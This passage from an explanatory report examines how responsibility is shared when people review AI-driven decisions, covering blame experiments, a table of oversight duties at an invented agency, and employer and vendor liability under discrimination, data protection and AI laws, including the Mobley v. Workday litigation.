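Automated advice can also change how responsible people feel. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) gave people scenarios in which they followed bad advice. Participants felt less responsible for the wrong choice when the advice came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert.

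In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one available and greyed out any others. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People left with one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under 2% of decisions.

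An organisation could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by adding a second button, even if neither button leads to a good result. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say it would be unreasonable to blame the person who has to make them. Reducing the choices from six to two didn't measurably improve accuracy, but people with only one action made the best decisions, which is another reason to treat a decision as automated when the software is reliable enough. Faas and colleagues didn't ask how responsible the overseer's employer was, which matters most for this comparison.

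Managers may also escape blame by relying on software. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment at a German university in which participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to another person or a machine. Delegating to a machine reduced the blame for a bad result, as measured by the rewards the delegators received, but delegating to a person did not. Only 35 people delegated to a person and 41 to a machine, so the evidence is limited. If the effect holds at work, a manager whose software ranks applicants badly will be blamed less than one whose assistant does.

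According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), whether people blamed an AI system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Their blame of developers depended on how much control they thought the developers had over the system's decisions. An organisation that publishes who set the cut-off, and why, would make its own control easier to see.

### Duties to assign before use

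Thompson recommends naming people in advance to monitor how an organisation works and to change it when necessary. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the harm. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about a service usually work in it.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls a review "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. It recommends minimum review budgets, thresholds for stopping the system and a named person responsible for the whole process. That more senior person could also become a crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Bank of America's compliance staff could recommend closing a client's accounts, but others could overrule them.

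Jarmak, writing about software development, says that if someone has responsibility without the authority, access, tools and time to act on it, the organisation should either supply what is missing or move the responsibility to someone who has it. The organisation should check whether the person can act by using that person's own user account, because an administrator's account may have powers that theirs lacks. The agency could ask the person meant to be able to stop the system to do so on a quiet morning, and time how long it takes.

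The table assigns duties at the invented agency. A smaller organisation could combine some of them, but the person who reads the audit shouldn't also staff the review. Each duty needs one named person and a deputy.

| Duty | Who holds it | What they need | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the system | Chief executive | Tests on the agency's own cases and the vendor's list of known faults | Using a tool whose errors they knew about or should have checked |
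| Set the cut-off | Head of the benefits service | Estimates of the errors on both sides of it, including cases nobody reads | Harm to people whose cases fall on the wrong side, if it was foreseeable |
| Staff the review | Operations director | Measured reading times, and control over either staff numbers or the number of cases | Targets that leave too little time to read a file |
| Decide each case | Caseworker | The evidence, enough time, the power to change the result and an "unsure" option | Failing to look when they could have |
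| Keep the records accurate | Records manager | Reports of errors from caseworkers and claimants | Known faults that stay in the files |
| Read the audit | Head of internal audit | The logs, the test results and direct access to the board | Ignoring or softening a bad result |
| Stop the system | Duty manager | A working off switch, written thresholds and a plan for handling cases without the software | Letting it run after it crosses a threshold |
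| Put individual cases right | Head of complaints | Access to the full record and the power to reverse a decision and pay arrears | Claimants who get no explanation or remedy |

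## Legal liability of the organisation and the software vendor

The invented agency can name someone for every duty in that table, but a court won't treat the table as a list of who is liable. A claimant will usually have a claim against the agency itself, even if a caseworker clicked "refuse". Discrimination law, data protection law and public law all tend to produce this result, though for different reasons and with different remedies.

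### Why the organisation stays liable when a reviewer clicked

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for discrimination that its employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not it knew or approved. It has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. The recruiter can be personally liable too. Personal liability is less likely in the United States, where the federal appeals court for the western states held in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993) that individual supervisors are not liable under two of the main employment discrimination laws.

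An employer can also discriminate without anyone intending to. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass to be eligible for promotion. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed at less than half the rate of others, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves, but they didn't have to explain why the disadvantage arose. The employer could then try to justify the test.

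An applicant challenging a ranking would likewise not have to explain how the model works. If the hypothetical employer's software places older applicants below number 200 unusually often, those applicants can challenge the practice of choosing interviewees from the top 200. The recruiter's careful reading of those 200 applications is not a defence to that claim.

Data protection law puts most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. An employer that ranks applicants is a controller. A vendor that handles the data only on the employer's instructions is a *processor*, with fewer duties. In *GP v juris*, decided in April 2024, a German company kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had objected, and blamed someone on its staff for not following instructions. The EU's Court of Justice held that blaming a staff member was not enough to escape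 liability, although the lawyer still had to prove that the breach had caused damage. An employer that tells recruiters to read every file therefore can't escape liability just by blaming a recruiter who didn't follow that instruction.

A public agency has a further problem, because officials with a legal power to decide must use it themselves. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but refused because his policy was to reject such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A caseworker who refuses every claim the software marks "refuse" is open to the same criticism.

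Officials can still have a policy of usually following a recommendation. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a department to refuse grants for items costing under £25 because the department had been willing to listen to reasons for making an exception. Parliament can also authorise automated decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation, which makes the *Lavender* argument harder to use against the Department for Work and Pensions.

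A claimant who wins on this ground usually gets a new decision but no compensation. The family that went two months without money might receive the missing benefit but still need another legal basis to claim the cost of their rent arrears.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: the allegations and the 2024 ruling

Many employers rank applicants with software that another company built, so a rejected applicant may want to sue the vendor. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, as the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software.

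Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One of the jobs closely matched contract work he was already doing for the same company. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that discrimination law covers employers and not software vendors. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. The judge held that a vendor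 can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses software or people to do it.

The judge contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company that makes spreadsheet software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the software's maker has taken no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in that choice by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

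The judge also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor isn't covered by the law either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor is treated as the employers' agent, it can be held liable.

Mobley lost on other points. The judge found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The remaining claims were for *disparate impact*, the American term for a practice that disadvantages a group. These claims do not require proof of intent.

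The 1:50 a.m. rejection helped persuade the judge that automation was plausible, but it may have an innocent explanation. If the employer had set a yes-or-no "kill question" and Mobley gave the disqualifying answer, the software would have been applying the employer's own rule. Workday's role would then be much closer to that of the spreadsheet maker.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

Under federal age discrimination law, people with similar claims can choose to join a *collective*. In May 2025 the judge provisionally approved one for applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines that phrase in three parts:

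- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday had argued that it recommended nobody and that its tools couldn't reject anyone without the employer's participation. The judge replied that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone, so showing an employer a "low" score could be enough. The 800 applicants whose applications the hypothetical employer never read would probably meet this definition if they were old enough, even though its software rejected nobody.

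Three rulings in 2026 went largely against Workday. HR Dive reports that in March the judge held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the question is likely to be appealed. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

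The June ruling concerned California's discrimination law. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the judge allowed the claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the applicants don't first have to establish that Workday's customers are liable. But she removed one applicant's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the applicants didn't have permission to add them.

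### Workday's argument that employers made every decision

In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to approve wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. They contend that Workday applies common screening logic across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and, in a separate filing, asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

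Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and that the customer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It argues that a court would therefore have to examine every job separately to find out whether Workday had acted as an agent. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective.

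The second point could be a serious obstacle. By Workday's count, the applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. An applicant the software never scored has no claim under the court's definition. Workday adds that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the tools caused the rejections.

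Workday's further claim that applicants reported "rejection or silence" from both groups of employers is less persuasive. Suppose 3% of older applicants get an interview where the features are off and 2% where they are on. The features would have reduced interviews by a third, but at least 97% of these applicants would report rejection or silence either way. A court would need interview rates for comparable jobs to see the difference.

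The argument that people made the decisions is also weaker than it looks. In 2025 the judge said that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a common question, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. But she was relying mostly on allegations. She will now examine the evidence more closely, and it may show that the features work too differently between employers for the question to have a single answer.

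| Question | Applicants' allegation | Workday's argument | Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, because employers delegate screening to it | No, because it only supplies software | Yes, if the alleged facts are true |
| Did Workday act as an agent? | Its tools reject and recommend applicants | Its customers make every decision | None yet |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes | No, they look only at qualifications | None yet |
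| Can applicants sue together? | Yes, because the tools share common logic | No, because every employer and job differs | Provisional approval for the age collective only |
| Can job applicants bring disparate-impact age claims? | Yes | No | Yes, but open to a later appeal |

The hearing on both filings is set for 9 March 2027. It concerns whether the applicants can sue together, so a win for them wouldn't establish that Workday discriminated. If the judge breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss its members' claims but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few people are likely to sue alone over a job they might not have got.

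### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act gives vendors and their customers separate duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The vendor can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to take.

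Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, retain the logs it controls, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

A vendor may breach Article 14 if its screen shows a fit score but no information about how to interpret it. An employer can buy an excellent product and still breach Article 26 by assigning human oversight to a recruiter who isn't allowed to depart from the ranking. The Act sets no minimum time per case, so it is less clear whether a trained recruiter with full authority but only 40 seconds per application has the necessary "support".

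These duties will apply to recruitment, access to public benefits and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, under Article 113 as amended in July 2026. A system on the market or in use before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore install a ranking tool in November 2027 and stay outside these rules for years. Courts or regulators will have to decide how large an update must be to end the exemption.

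The EU AI Act provides for fines but doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make compensation claims easier, then withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether product liability covers a lost job or benefit

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

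A lost job or benefit is not on that list. Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive, though a person may be able to claim for them under other laws. A rejected applicant therefore can't use the directive to recover the salary they would have earned.

A delayed case could be different if the delay leads to illness. Suppose a claimant in the EU loses their home, urgency software leaves their message at the bottom of the queue, and they develop pneumonia after sleeping outside. Pneumonia is a covered injury, but the claimant would still have to establish that the software was defective and that the defect caused the illness. If they did, a caseworker's mistake wouldn't reduce the vendor's liability to the claimant.

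### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 and covers job applicants. It applies where a tool's output "materially influences" an important decision, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) notes that ranking and scoring can meet this test. The law excludes tools that only organise or present information for human review, but a ranking does more than organise or present information when it determines which 800 applications go unread.

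If such a tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask for a review by a trained person with authority to override the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The vendor must supply instructions for that review and disclose the tool's known limitations. Human involvement in the original decision doesn't by itself remove these duties.

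Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so rejected applicants can't sue under it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation. The law's current status is slightly uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI, an AI company, challenged the earlier law, and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on detailed rules on 26 October. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

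### California's employment rules

California's civil rights regulator has applied rules to automated hiring tools since 1 October 2025. Unlike the state's privacy rules, these rules also cover software that helps a person decide, so they still apply to a fit score even if a recruiter reviews it carefully.

The rules confirm that an employer can break discrimination law by using an automated tool, and that a company screening applicants on its behalf can be its agent. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that found a problem and ignored it may therefore be in a weaker position in court than if it had not tested.

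### What contracts and records can shift

A contract between an employer and a vendor can settle which of them ultimately bears the cost of a claim. The vendor might promise to reimburse the employer for claims caused by a fault in the software, usually up to a limit. But the contract does not reduce what the employer owes a rejected applicant, who never signed it. If a court orders the employer to pay €20,000 and the vendor has agreed to cover up to €12,000, the employer owes the applicant the full €20,000 and must then try to recover the €12,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the employer bears the whole cost.

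Several legal rules protect the affected person. Judge Lin noted that American employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party. Under the GDPR, if a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same damage, the person can claim full compensation from either one. Under the Product Liability Directive, a vendor can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

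Colorado law voids any contract term that protects a vendor or customer from the cost of its own discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The law divides liability for discrimination by relative fault, and the vendor is generally liable only for uses it intended or marketed, as Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* explains. An employer that chooses managers with a tool sold for hiring warehouse workers should expect a larger share of the liability.

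Contracts also determine who can obtain the evidence. Workday stores its customers' applicant data, but its contracts let it look at confidential personal data only in certain circumstances, such as under a court order. Workday's bias tests are even harder to obtain. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the applicants couldn't see the test data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood).

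An employer that plans to defend itself with its vendor's tests could face the same difficulty. Before it buys the tool, it should secure the right to run its own tests, see the vendor's test results, and use both sets of results in court. The contract should also require the vendor to report known faults and software updates, and to preserve each suggestion as the reviewer saw it. The employer needs its own record of what the reviewer did next, because the vendor may not have one.

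### How a claim of human review can help or hurt in court

Evidence of a real review can help an employer show that a decision falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions, or that the recruiter rejected someone for a good reason unrelated to the ranking. If the applicant ranked 150 lacked a required licence and the recruiter recorded that at the time, the employer has a strong answer to that applicant's claim. It has no such answer for the applicant ranked 640, because no recruiter considered that application.

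Claiming that a person reviewed the decision can also hurt the employer. If a recruiter read the file and missed an obvious error, the employer can't easily blame the rejection on an unforeseeable software fault. If the log shows that nobody opened the file, the employer has given the court a false account of its process. Uber argued that two employees had approved each account closure, but this failed on appeal for three drivers because Uber couldn't show what those employees had contributed.

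Blaming the software is no safer for the employer. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Where no such rule exists, the employer still chose the tool and relied on its results.

A vendor that says its customers make the decisions weakens the case that they delegated hiring to its software. Workday told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). But it had promised on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and Judge Lin cited those words when she accepted the agent theory. A vendor that advertises automatic decisions will struggle to persuade a court that its product only makes suggestions. This defence may also harm the vendor's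 customers, since an applicant who loses because the court finds that employers made the decisions may sue the employers next.

An applicant has to choose carefully between arguing that the software made the decision and arguing that a recruiter did. Arguing that the software decided gives the applicant a better case against the vendor and more in common with other applicants. Arguing that a recruiter decided may make it easier to prove what happened in a single case, but harder to join a group claim. The applicant often can't know which account is true until the employer discloses its records.

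A discrimination claim can fail even if the court never decides whether the employer used AI. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, discuss two recent cases where this happened, but warn that the employer's account of its screening process can still affect the claim. Before telling a court that a person made every decision, an employer's lawyers should trace several rejections through the system's log, including some from the bottom of the ranking.
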